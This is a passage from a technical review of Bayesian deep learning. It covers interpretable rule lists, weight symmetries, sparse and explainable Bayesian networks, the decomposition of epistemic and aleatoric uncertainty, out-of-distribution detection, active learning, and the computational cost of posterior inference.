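where w_i is the weight, x_i the feature's value and x̃_i its value in the baseline case. For a house 50 square metres larger than the baseline house, size contributes €150,000, with a standard deviation of €10,000. For a house 10 square metres larger, it contributes €30,000, with a standard deviation of €2,000. Classical statistics supplies a confidence interval for the same coefficient, usually a similar one when data are plentiful, so this benefit isn't exclusively Bayesian.

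Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, built a posterior over lists of if-then rules. One of their lists predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

| Rule, applied in order | Chance of survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adult male | 21% | 19–23% |
| Otherwise, third class | 44% | 38–51% |
| Otherwise, first class | 96% | 92–99% |
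| Everyone else | 88% | 82–94% |

The probabilities come from Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the passengers who reach each rule. The intervals are calculated with the list held fixed, so they include uncertainty about the survival rate of women and children in third class, but not about whether "third class" is the right condition to use.

The lists are readable mainly because the prior favours few rules with few conditions each. Letham and colleagues used the method to predict strokes within a year among 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, choosing from more than 4,000 possible factors. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a patient who had a stroke gets a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. A single list of seven rules had an AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already used.

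When Letham and colleagues averaged over the whole posterior, the AUC rose to 0.775, matching the best non-Bayesian method they tried. But they write that a classifier that uses the entire posterior is "no longer interpretable", because a doctor can't check a prediction against thousands of lists at once. They suggest predicting with the average and showing the user a few lists from the posterior as examples. That is a reasonable compromise, although none of the examples is the calculation that produced the prediction.

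### Weights that can trade places

A neural network has no counterpart to the price of a square metre. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x)

If the first unit has w₁ = 2 and v₁ = 2, and the second has w₂ = −1 and v₂ = 1, the network computes 4x for positive inputs and |x| for negative ones. Swapping the units gives w₁ = −1, v₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and v₂ = 2, which changes all four weights but leaves the function the same.

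If the prior treats the units alike, the posterior gives both settings the same density. The posterior for w₁ then has one group of values around 2 and another around −1, and more data won't remove either. A 95% interval for w₁ would include zero, but that wouldn't mean the unit is unnecessary. Averaging the two settings gives each unit w = 0.5 and v = 1.5, so the network computes 1.5x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, which is wrong everywhere except at zero.

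The units in a hidden layer of ten can be reordered in about 3.6 million ways without changing the network's output. A Gaussian around one trained network covers only one of these orderings, so its intervals are narrower than the full posterior's and look easier to read. But after retraining, a different unit might have the same role, and an interval for "unit 1" would then describe something else.

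Rescaling causes a different problem, which Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, illustrate with an even smaller network:

f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x)

Halving w₁ and doubling w₂ leaves the function unchanged. But a Gaussian approximation centred at (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each weight, gives the equivalent setting (0.5, 2) only about a twelfth of the density at the centre.

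Søren Hauberg, one of Roy's co-authors, argued in an August 2026 lecture at DTU's *Bayesian deep learning* PhD school in Denmark that such an approximation violates the basic rules of probability, because it gives a single function several density values. This overstates the problem, since the probability of a set of functions is the total probability of all the weights that produce them, and densities may vary among those weights without contradiction. If the prior is a Gaussian on the weights, even an exact posterior gives unequal densities to weights that produce the same function. In practice, the approximation is flawed because it depends on which of the equivalent settings training reaches, and because a Gaussian has the wrong shape.

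The settings equivalent to (1, 1) lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, but a Gaussian spreads along straight lines. A small step from (1, 1) that raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount barely changes the function, so the data do little to limit the Gaussian's width in that direction. A larger step in the same direction, to (1.7, 0.3), cuts the function's slope from 1 to 0.51. Samples from that region fit the training data badly, a known problem with the Laplace approximation in large networks.

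The example also explains why Laplace approximations predict better when a linear approximation replaces the network, even though this adds a second source of error. The linear version of w₁w₂ is 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1). At (1.7, 0.3) this still equals 1, so the bad samples become harmless. Roy and colleagues also built a sampler that follows the curve, and it fitted better than the ordinary Laplace approximation. Hauberg, who said of the field that "Bayesian methods give you what you want, but they don't work," now thinks that approach takes too much computation to be worth using.

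Papamarkou and colleagues call the dependence on parametrization arguably the most fundamental flaw of Gaussian approximations. They also acknowledge that interpretable inference from deep networks still needs research, and the symmetries support this. Javier Antorán suggests in his thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, that networks may be able to do things like drive a car, which nobody can easily reduce to readable rules, precisely because their individual weights are opaque. If he is right, a more informative distribution over the weights won't make them readable, and it makes more sense to ask about properties of the network that don't depend on how its units are numbered.

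### Which inputs matter?

One such property is whether the network uses a given input at all. Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s, gives all the weights leaving input i a common prior width s_i, and infers that width from the data:

w_ij ~ N(0, s_i²)

The evidence penalizes needless flexibility, so it favours a small prior width for the weights of an input that doesn't help. Swapping hidden units leaves the widths unchanged. But users have to put the inputs on a common scale first, because a length in millimetres needs weights a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres, however relevant it is.

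Latent binary networks give each weight an on-off switch. Hubin and Storvik (2019), in *Combining Model and Parameter Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, put a joint posterior over the switches and the weights. With K weights there are 2^K possible structures, so they have to approximate this posterior. The approximation gives each weight an inclusion probability, which is the posterior probability that its switch is on. Keeping only the weights whose inclusion probability is above one half gives a sparse network. Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin (2023), in *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows*, used a more flexible approximation, which produced sparser networks that also predicted better.

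In these networks, an input still had to pass through every layer, even if its effect was linear. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025) connected the inputs directly to every layer, so that the method could discard layers it didn't need. In a test on artificial data with four inputs, the label depended only on whether the sum of two of them was above its median. The network kept two of its 1,544 weights, one for each relevant input, and was 99.9% accurate. An ordinary network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights (an L1 penalty) kept about eight.

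They then made an irrelevant input increasingly correlated with a relevant one. At a correlation of 0.99, the method wrongly kept the irrelevant input in all ten runs. With the more flexible approximation, this happened at a correlation of only 0.71. The penalized network also failed at 0.99. Scientific measurements are often correlated, so an inclusion probability above one half is weak evidence that a particular gene or protein matters when others vary with it.

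On MNIST, the starting network had 1.3 million weights. The table gives median results over ten runs.

| Method | Weights kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input-skip latent binary network | 887 | 96.7% |
| Bayesian linear model with switches | 606 | 91.9% |
| Ordinary network, strong L1 penalty | 1,093 | 90.6% |
| Ordinary network, weak L1 penalty | 12,276 | 98.4% |
| Bayesian network with a different sparsity prior | 29,342 | 98.0% |

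At around a thousand weights, the new Bayesian method is clearly better than the penalized network. Its advantage over the best ordinary methods is probably smaller, since Høyheim and colleagues cite a pruning technique that reached 95% with about 1,300 weights. Sparsity also didn't guarantee good probabilities. On breast tumour and mouse protein data, the new method was less well calibrated than several other sparse Bayesian networks.

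Nobody can follow 887 weights in their head, so the digit network isn't transparent in Lipton's sense of a calculation that a person could work through. Still, a map of the pixels it uses shows that it mostly ignores the edges of the image. A network for recognizing facial expressions kept only 24 weights, and it used pixels around the mouth to recognize happiness. But it classified just 58% of faces correctly, compared with 75% for a version with convolutional layers. Høyheim and colleagues couldn't trace the paths from inputs to outputs through those layers, so the more accurate network was harder to interpret.

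These sparse networks involve the same compromise as the rule lists. A person reads a diagram of one structure chosen from the posterior, while the full Bayesian prediction averages over many.

### Explanations with error bars

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 30% chance of defaulting, with a 95% interval from 15% to 45%. The bank might have someone review the application because of the interval, but the interval doesn't show the applicant which facts raised the estimate. A posterior describes the uncertainty in a prediction, and it can help explain the prediction only when combined with a method that produces explanations.

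A linear explanation of a ReLU network's output is exact near almost any input, because the network is piecewise linear. The output there is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a regression, and each posterior sample gives a different set of coefficients. Høyheim and colleagues use the spread of these coefficients to put credible intervals on each input's contribution. Swapping hidden units doesn't affect the intervals, because it rearranges the weights without changing the function.

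For an image classifier, a heatmap scores each pixel by its relevance to the classification, and it is usually computed from a single network. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) proposed computing a map for each of many networks sampled from a posterior, then using low percentiles for a cautious explanation and high percentiles for a riskier one. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of each pixel's relevance over the sampled networks. A pixel that scores highly on the 5th-percentile map is relevant in at least 95% of the samples, while the 95th-percentile map also includes pixels that are relevant in only a few.

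An average map can hide this disagreement. Bykov and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to sample explanations for one picture of trousers, then clustered them into seven groups that emphasized different parts of the picture. They interpret the groups as different strategies for recognizing trousers. That is plausible, but a clustering algorithm can also divide a continuous range of maps into groups, and one example isn't enough to tell whether the strategies are distinct.

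They also ran a test with a known answer by pasting handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs. A good explanation should put its relevance on the digit. The table shows the average share of positive relevance that fell there, which would be 25% for a random map.

| Approximation | Single network | Average map | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 100 networks | Not tested | 94% | 99.99% | 77% |
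| Monte Carlo dropout | 92% | 91% | 99% | 87% |
| Laplace approximation | 85% | 85% | 78% | 70% |

The cautious map was almost perfect when it came from the ensemble, but worse than a single network's map when it came from the Laplace approximation. It also covered little of the digit. The 95th-percentile maps covered far more, but they also showed some relevance in the background. Averaging the maps was not much better than using a single network, so the benefit came from looking at the spread.

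A network classified patches of lung tissue as cancerous or not with 87% accuracy. Bykov and colleagues compared its heatmaps with cancer cells that experts had marked. The AUC for picking out those cells was 0.65 for a single network's map and 0.72 for the 99th-percentile map, though both scores varied a lot from image to image. They write that the maps will speed up diagnosis and reduce the risk of missing a tumour, but they didn't test this with pathologists.

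Sampled networks can agree on a misleading feature. In one collection of photographs, many pictures of horses carry a watermark, and earlier researchers had found that a network used it to recognize horses. Bykov and colleagues found the watermark on the 5th-percentile map too, so at least 95% of the sampled networks relied on it. This is useful to an engineer because it shows that the watermark wasn't just a quirk of one heatmap. But all the networks had learned from the same flawed data, and nothing in the posterior indicated that the watermark was a bad way to recognize horses.

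### Why is the model unsure?

People may also want to know what makes a model uncertain about a particular case. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest plausible change to the input that would make the model confident. An obvious approach is to follow the gradient of the uncertainty, but this tends to produce meaningless noise that happens to lower it, much as an attacker's changes can fool a classifier. Their method therefore searches among inputs that a separate generative model can produce. It minimizes

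H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where x₀ is the original input, x(z) is the input that the generative model produces from a short code z, H measures the model's uncertainty about the label y, and d is the distance from the original. For a badly written digit, the answer might be the same digit with its lower part corrected. The correction points to the strokes that caused the doubt.

Antorán and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people. They showed machine learning graduate students a case on which the model was uncertain and a related case on which it was certain, then asked whether it would be certain about a third. The data concerned law school students and criminal defendants. Ten people took each version of the test:

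| How the certain case was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| By another person | 62% |
| At random | 62% |
| Following the gradient | 53% |

This is the most direct evidence that people came to understand a Bayesian network better. The difference is large, but the groups were small and the participants had technical training. They also learned to predict when the model's uncertainty would be high, which is different from knowing whether that uncertainty is justified or how to act on it.

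The explanations depend heavily on the generative model. When the model was too simple, the explanations highlighted details it couldn't reproduce, whether or not those details had caused the uncertainty. Several changes may also remove the same uncertainty, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method to produce a set of explanations instead of one.

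CLUE works with any differentiable measure of uncertainty, and Antorán and colleagues also applied it to ordinary networks. The user study didn't test how much of the participants' success depended on the model having a posterior.

### Posterior samples as a measuring instrument

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats the redundancy of a network's weights as a source of information. It asks how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to

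ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. With one parameter and a loss of w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², they fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. In Roy's two-weight network, the good settings near (1, 1) form a thin strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 again. The network has two weights but, near that point, only the complexity of a model with one.

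Lau and colleagues, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), estimate λ around the weights w* that ordinary training has found. They sample nearby weights from a tempered posterior, with a penalty for straying too far, and calculate

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example, E is the average over the samples, and β, usually 1/ln n, sets the temperature. If the loss is w², the samples' average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and the formula correctly returns 1/2.

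Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). The estimate rose and levelled off in stages that matched changes in the models' behaviour. A small language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

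Newer methods rely on covariances between posterior samples. If one gives training example i slightly more weight, the posterior average of any quantity φ changes at the rate

−Cov(φ, ℓ_i)

where ℓ_i is the loss on that example. Suppose samples that do badly on one training sentence also tend to do badly on a test question. Then giving the sentence more weight should improve the answer. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), Kreer and colleagues use this to estimate which training examples affected a prediction. The classical method has to invert a matrix of second derivatives, which is impossible when some directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged. Theirs doesn't, and it predicted the results of retraining experiments at least as well as the best existing methods.

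Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to parts of a network in *Structural Inference* (2025). They measure how an attention head, a component that a transformer uses to relate words to each other, would respond if the data contained slightly more of some kind of text, such as computer code. They call these responses susceptibilities, and the pattern of susceptibilities separated the heads that continue repeated patterns from those that complete common phrases. In 2026, *Towards Spectroscopy* used susceptibilities to group words in context for a language model with 14 million parameters. The resulting clusters, about 500 of them, included grammatical patterns, code and mathematical notation.

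These results are promising for interpretability, but they don't support replacing a trained network with its posterior. The samples come only from the neighbourhood of one solution, at a temperature chosen for the purpose, and the network still predicts with a single set of weights. A biased sampler may be good enough if its measurements match what the network does. A person still has to work out what the members of a cluster have in common.

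## Does the spread of a posterior measure what a model does not know?

The spread of a posterior measures how much a prediction varies across plausible parameter settings, which is only part of the model's uncertainty. It leaves out any error that all the settings share. Researchers usually estimate the spread from ensembles or dropout, and that estimate can shrink when a network is large or has little training data, which are cases where one would expect it to grow. The spread is still useful for choosing which examples to label, and often for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

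### Two ways to predict 50%

The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a prediction in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A yes-or-no prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 0% or 100% has none. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, set out the standard decomposition:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + I(y; θ)

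Researchers interpret the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty, since it would remain even if we knew the parameters. They interpret the second term, the mutual information between the outcome y and the parameters θ, as epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when every parameter setting gives the same prediction. The table compares two pairs of posterior samples, each pair averaging 50%.

| Predictions of the two samples | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
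|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The first two samples both give each outcome a probability of one half. The other two each put almost all the probability on one outcome, but on opposite ones. Mutual information is symmetric, so 0.92 bits is also the average information that one observed outcome would give about which sample in the second pair is right. One outcome would therefore nearly settle the question for that pair, but it would not help to choose between the first two samples.

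The epistemic term only estimates how much more data will reduce the uncertainty, and sometimes does so badly, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. After three successes in three trials, the forecast of 0.8 for the machine has an entropy of 0.72 bits, of which 0.12 is epistemic. If the machine never fails, unlimited data would reduce the entropy by the full 0.72 bits. If it works half the time, unlimited data would raise the entropy to 1 bit. The 0.12 is the average reduction over all the success rates in the posterior, so it can be far off for a particular machine.

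The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. If the machine fails on humid days, a model without humidity as an input treats the failures as noise, but a model that includes humidity can learn to predict them.

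### Errors that every sample shares

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that the decomposition counts a model's systematic errors as noise. For numerical predictions, researchers usually split the variance instead of the entropy. When the straight-line model of y = x² is fitted to 10,000 points, this split assigns 99.99% of the predictive variance at x = 0 to noise, although the data contain none, and 0.01% to uncertainty about the line.

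A neural network is flexible enough to follow the curve, but Jiménez and colleagues argue that the problem remains because limited data and penalties on large weights still pull the fit away from the truth. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Each network in a deep ensemble predicted a mean and a noise level. The ensemble failed to follow the oscillations and overestimated the noise there, and its epistemic uncertainty was low because its members made similar errors.

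Jiménez and colleagues also argue that the disagreement among a deep ensemble's members captures only part of the variation it should. A different random start or a different training set would have produced a different network, but the members all share one training set. To measure both effects, they drew 20 data sets and trained networks from ten random starts on each. The spread across these networks was larger than the ensemble's spread. The other methods they tried, including one that resamples the training data, also gave too small a spread.

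A Bayesian can object to this benchmark because a posterior describes what to believe given the observed data, not how the answer would vary across other data sets. The posterior's spread matches that variation when the model is well specified and there is plenty of data, but it need not match otherwise. The objection doesn't help with the shared errors, because there the posterior is narrow and wrong. Jiménez and colleagues advise users to check for such errors separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

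### More data of the same kind

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the mutual-information measure. Young's construction is equivalent to one in which all the training data come from one factory, where each test result is a fair coin toss. At a second factory, either every result is a pass or every result is a fail, with equal prior probability. A prediction for the second factory has 1 bit of entropy, all of it epistemic by that measure, because knowing which is true would make the result certain. A million more results from the first factory would leave it at 1 bit, but one result from the second would remove it.

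The dead pixel in the MNIST images is similar. More ordinary digits would provide no information about its weight, but a few images with the pixel lit would.

One can reply that "reducible" only means reducible by some data. Young answers that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect, and that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same. Young would therefore split epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that requires data from elsewhere. The distinction is practical because an engineer can't tell from a single epistemic score which kind of data to collect.

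Young also tested whether ensembles estimate the epistemic term correctly. In a noisier version of the problem, the second factory's results follow its hidden rule 90% of the time, and the true epistemic term is 0.53 bits. Disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. When networks train across many simulated versions of the problem, the best single forecast is 50%, and every member learns it. The ensemble's forecasts then resemble the first pair of samples in the table, whereas samples from the posterior would give 0.9 and 0.1, close to the second pair.

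Most ensembles train on one data set, not on many versions of a problem. For that case Young analysed a linear model with more weights than data points. If the random starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is

(α/τ)² × the exact posterior variance

Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, even though the data and the prior stay the same. Real networks are not linear, but the result shows that an ensemble can overstate epistemic uncertainty as well as understate it, so its estimate isn't always a safe lower bound.

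### Weights that share the work

The spread of the weights themselves is an even worse guide to what a model does not know. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and more ReLU units than the true function needs. Suppose a single unit is enough, and it computes 2 ReLU(2x), which is 4x for positive inputs. Two units can produce the same output if one computes ReLU(x) and the other √3 ReLU(√3x). The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases. Infinitely many other pairs of units also give the same output and the same sum, so neither the data nor a Gaussian prior can favour one over another.

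With unlimited data, the posterior therefore converges on the right function but stays spread out over the ways of dividing that function among the hidden units. Rügamer checked this by generating data from a network with five hidden units and sampling the posteriors of networks with 5 to 40 units, using up to 16,384 data points. In the five-unit networks, the predictions converged on the truth while the total variance of the weights stayed constant, because the units could still be swapped without changing the predictions. In the wider networks, the sampled divisions closely followed the distribution the theory predicts.

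Mutual information doesn't include this spread, because dividing the work differently doesn't change any prediction. Rügamer agrees that measuring uncertainty in the function largely avoids the problem. But the spread still affects algorithms that use the weights' uncertainty directly. For example, some methods for learning a series of tasks limit changes to the weights that seem important to earlier tasks. Rügamer found that the redundant spread distorted these estimates of importance and made the network adapt less well.

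### Disagreement that shrinks

Fellaji and Pennerath tested two common expectations about the epistemic term. It should fall as the training set grows and rise with the number of parameters, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with Monte Carlo dropout, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying network width and the number of training examples.

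On MNIST, more data reduced the estimated epistemic uncertainty, as expected, but so did more parameters. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was low for large networks with few training images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. They call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". An ensemble of ResNet-18 networks showed a similar pattern, with the estimate rising as images were added to training sets of fewer than about 1,000. Accuracy did not have the same problem, since larger networks were somewhat more accurate for a given training set.

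These experiments used ensembles and dropout, so they don't show how an exact posterior would behave. The expectation that larger networks should be more uncertain is also debatable. Neal designed priors under which the variety of functions stays stable as a network widens, and with such a prior extra weights need not add uncertainty about the function. The result for small training sets is harder to explain away, because networks that have seen a few hundred photographs should disagree more than networks that have seen thousands. A follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), restored both expected trends with a modified loss that makes ensemble members conflict, but could not explain why the uncertainty collapses in larger networks.

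Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, as an ensemble does. If four samples predict 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01, and each of two groups contains one high and one low prediction, both groups average to 0.5. The groups then agree perfectly, so comparing them doesn't reveal the 0.92 bits of disagreement among the samples. Kirsch saw this effect when dividing 24 image classifiers into groups. As the groups grew larger, the disagreement between them shrank and became somewhat less effective at separating house numbers from the CIFAR-10 photographs used in training.

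Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in a single wide MNIST network by searching for ten sub-networks that each fitted the training data but used different weights. Their mutual information nearly matched that of an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks. This is suggestive, but the search rewarded sub-networks for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch accepts that the experiment doesn't prove the explanation.

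### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detection depends on whether unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, so a smaller epistemic term need not make it harder. In Kirsch's tests, wider MNIST networks had lower mutual information on every data set but were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. Fellaji and Pennerath found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 could give house numbers lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar photographs. This happened with large networks trained on few images and with small networks trained on many, and in both cases picking out unfamiliar images by their uncertainty was worse than guessing. Detection worked well with large networks and plenty of data.

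Better sampling might not solve this. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) questioned whether even an exact posterior should flag unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) developed the argument in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. If a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input, data from a small region soon show which one is right. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, however strange the next input is.

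Whether uncertainty grows away from the data therefore depends on the prior over functions. A Gaussian process with the common squared-exponential kernel assumes that the function's values at distant inputs are almost unrelated. After one noiseless observation, and with a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance d is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ is the distance over which the function typically varies. The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ, so it works as an alarm. If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, one noiseless observation away from the origin fixes the slope and the variance is zero everywhere. Both posteriors are exact.

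D'Angelo and Henning examined the priors that ordinary network designs imply. For infinitely wide networks they could compute the posterior exactly, and with ReLU units its uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly on the same two-dimensional problem. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, the highest uncertainty for a familiar digit was well above the lowest for a picture of clothing. This compares only the extremes, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

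Networks with cosine units came close to the squared-exponential kernel and were much better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, at least in low dimensions. But a prior that is good for detection may be worse for prediction. On data from a repeating curve, a prior that assumed repetition had about half the test error of the squared-exponential prior (0.014 against 0.029), but it was also confident far outside the training range, so inputs there were not flagged. If the pattern does continue, that confidence is justified. A model can therefore be justifiably confident on an input unlike its training data, and a detector that relies on epistemic uncertainty will miss that input.

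### Choosing what to label

The strongest case for mutual information comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next. Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) picks the example with the highest mutual information. It would choose the second pair in the table over the first, although both predictions are 50%. The scores only need to rank the examples usefully, so the program picks the same examples even if every score is ten times too small.

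Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that BALD is useful for this purpose, though they criticize its usual interpretation. They say the score is often better seen as a rough measure of how much one would learn about the parameters from the next label. Even then, choosing by the score can waste labels on parameters that hardly affect the predictions a user cares about. Kirsch also defends mutual information, arguing that it needs only a training procedure that responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. *BALD-SAM* (2026) adapts BALD to choose the next prompt for a model that outlines objects in images.

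The best measure depends on the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but that a measure based on classification errors consistently did better in active learning. Suppose two posterior samples assign one class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51. Their mutual information is 0.27 bits, but the error-based measure is zero because both samples predict that class. Someone who wants accurate labels has little reason to resolve that disagreement. Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, report that BatchBALD, which uses mutual information to choose batches of examples, can treat noise as epistemic uncertainty and choose examples that are too similar.

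### Sets of probabilities

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single probability distribution can't fully express ignorance, and that models should use sets of probabilities instead. For an untested machine, a uniform prior on the success rate gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial. A uniform prior on the chance of two successes in a row seems just as neutral, but it gives a 2/3 chance of success on that trial. Someone who knows nothing about the machine has no reason to prefer either prior.

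One alternative is to use every Beta prior with the weight of two imaginary trials, whatever their results. The predicted chance of success then ranges from 0 to 1 before any trials, from 0.6 to 1 after three successes in three trials, and from 0.993 to 1 after 300 in 300. Laplace's rule gives the midpoint of each range. The width of the range shows how much the prediction depends on the prior, which a single posterior doesn't show.

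Manchingal and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, methods based on such sets detected unfamiliar images better than a deep ensemble, a Laplace approximation and a variational network, and were also more accurate and better calibrated. They advocate these methods, and their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using sets from other differences in training. To act on a set, a user often still needs a single probability, which they take from the set's centre. Like a posterior, a set also doesn't reveal an error that all its members share, as when straight lines are fitted to a curve.

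## What does full Bayesian inference cost?

Nobody can compute a large network's posterior exactly, and the most careful attempt to sample one took about 120,000 times as many passes through the data as ordinary training. The fastest approximations add about a minute or less to hours of training, and recent approximate samplers take about as long as training itself. These methods save computation by leaving out part of the posterior, and many still need tens or thousands of passes through the network for each prediction.

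### Why the posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule divides by p(D), the likelihood averaged over the prior. For a neural network, computing p(D) means integrating over every possible setting of the parameters, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The machine in the earlier examples had one parameter, so a computer could try a hundred success rates and add up the results. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million weights. Trying just two values for each would give 2^25,600,000 combinations, a number with 7.7 million digits.

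Drawing weight settings at random from the prior doesn't help, because almost none of them fit the data. Suppose a good fit requires every weight to be in the correct half of its range. One draw in 1,024 would qualify with ten weights, and about one in 10³⁰ with a hundred.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids p(D) by comparing only two settings at a time. The divisor cancels from the ratio:

p(θ′ | D) / p(θ | D) = p(D | θ′) p(θ′) / [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ]

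The simplest version of Markov chain Monte Carlo proposes a random step from θ to θ′ and accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the posterior density at θ′ to that at θ, or always if the ratio is above 1. A network's posterior has many separate peaks, and the chain has difficulty moving between them because the settings in between are worse. A step that raises the average loss over 50,000 training images by only 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by 50, so if the prior density is unchanged, the chain accepts it with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the chain never reaches a peak whose settings predict differently, the average leaves those predictions out.

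### Training, memory, prediction and effort

Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a gradient over the whole training set. With 50,000 training images, ordinary training in batches of 128 makes 391 updates in the time one such step takes. The sampler also needs many of these steps to produce one useful sample.

Memory limits the Gaussian approximations. To describe how d weights vary together, a Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with d² entries. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough. At four bytes per entry, ResNet-50 needs

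(25.6 × 10⁶)² / 2 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 1.3 petabytes. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| What the computer stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 25.6 million | 102 megabytes |
| A variance for each weight (diagonal covariance) | 25.6 million | 102 megabytes |
| 1,000 posterior samples | 25.6 billion | 102 gigabytes |
| Every variance and covariance | 330 trillion | 1.3 petabytes |

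The computing needed for prediction grows with the number of posterior samples, since each sample is a different network that must be run separately. If the individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 100 of them leaves a random error of about 0.02, and reducing that to 0.002 takes 10,000. Prediction can soon require more computing than training. A training step on one image takes roughly three times as much computing as a prediction, so training for 200 passes over 50,000 images takes about as much as 30 million predictions. With 1,000 posterior samples, predictions for only 30,000 images would take the same amount.

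Finally, full Bayesian inference takes people's time. In *Bayesian uncertainty quantification for machine-learned models in physics* (2022), a discussion among five researchers, Koumoutsakos and Papadimitriou point out that a model derived from physical laws can easily encode what scientists know in its priors, whereas priors for machine-learned models are hard to develop. Yarin Gal, another participant, says that using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo well takes specialist knowledge of machine learning. Sommer and Rügamer worry less about priors, since recent samplers have predicted well with plain Gaussian ones. But such priors also caused the failures on corrupted images.

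Users must also choose step sizes and check whether the chains have converged. When Sommer and colleagues ran the basic version of their sampler on a network with 428,000 weights, it diverged at every step size they tried. For neural networks, comparing weights between chains doesn't show whether they have converged, and Sommer and Rügamer warn that checks on predictions can favour chains that are misleadingly alike.

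### Gaussians around a trained network

A Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights θ̂ and proceeds in three steps:

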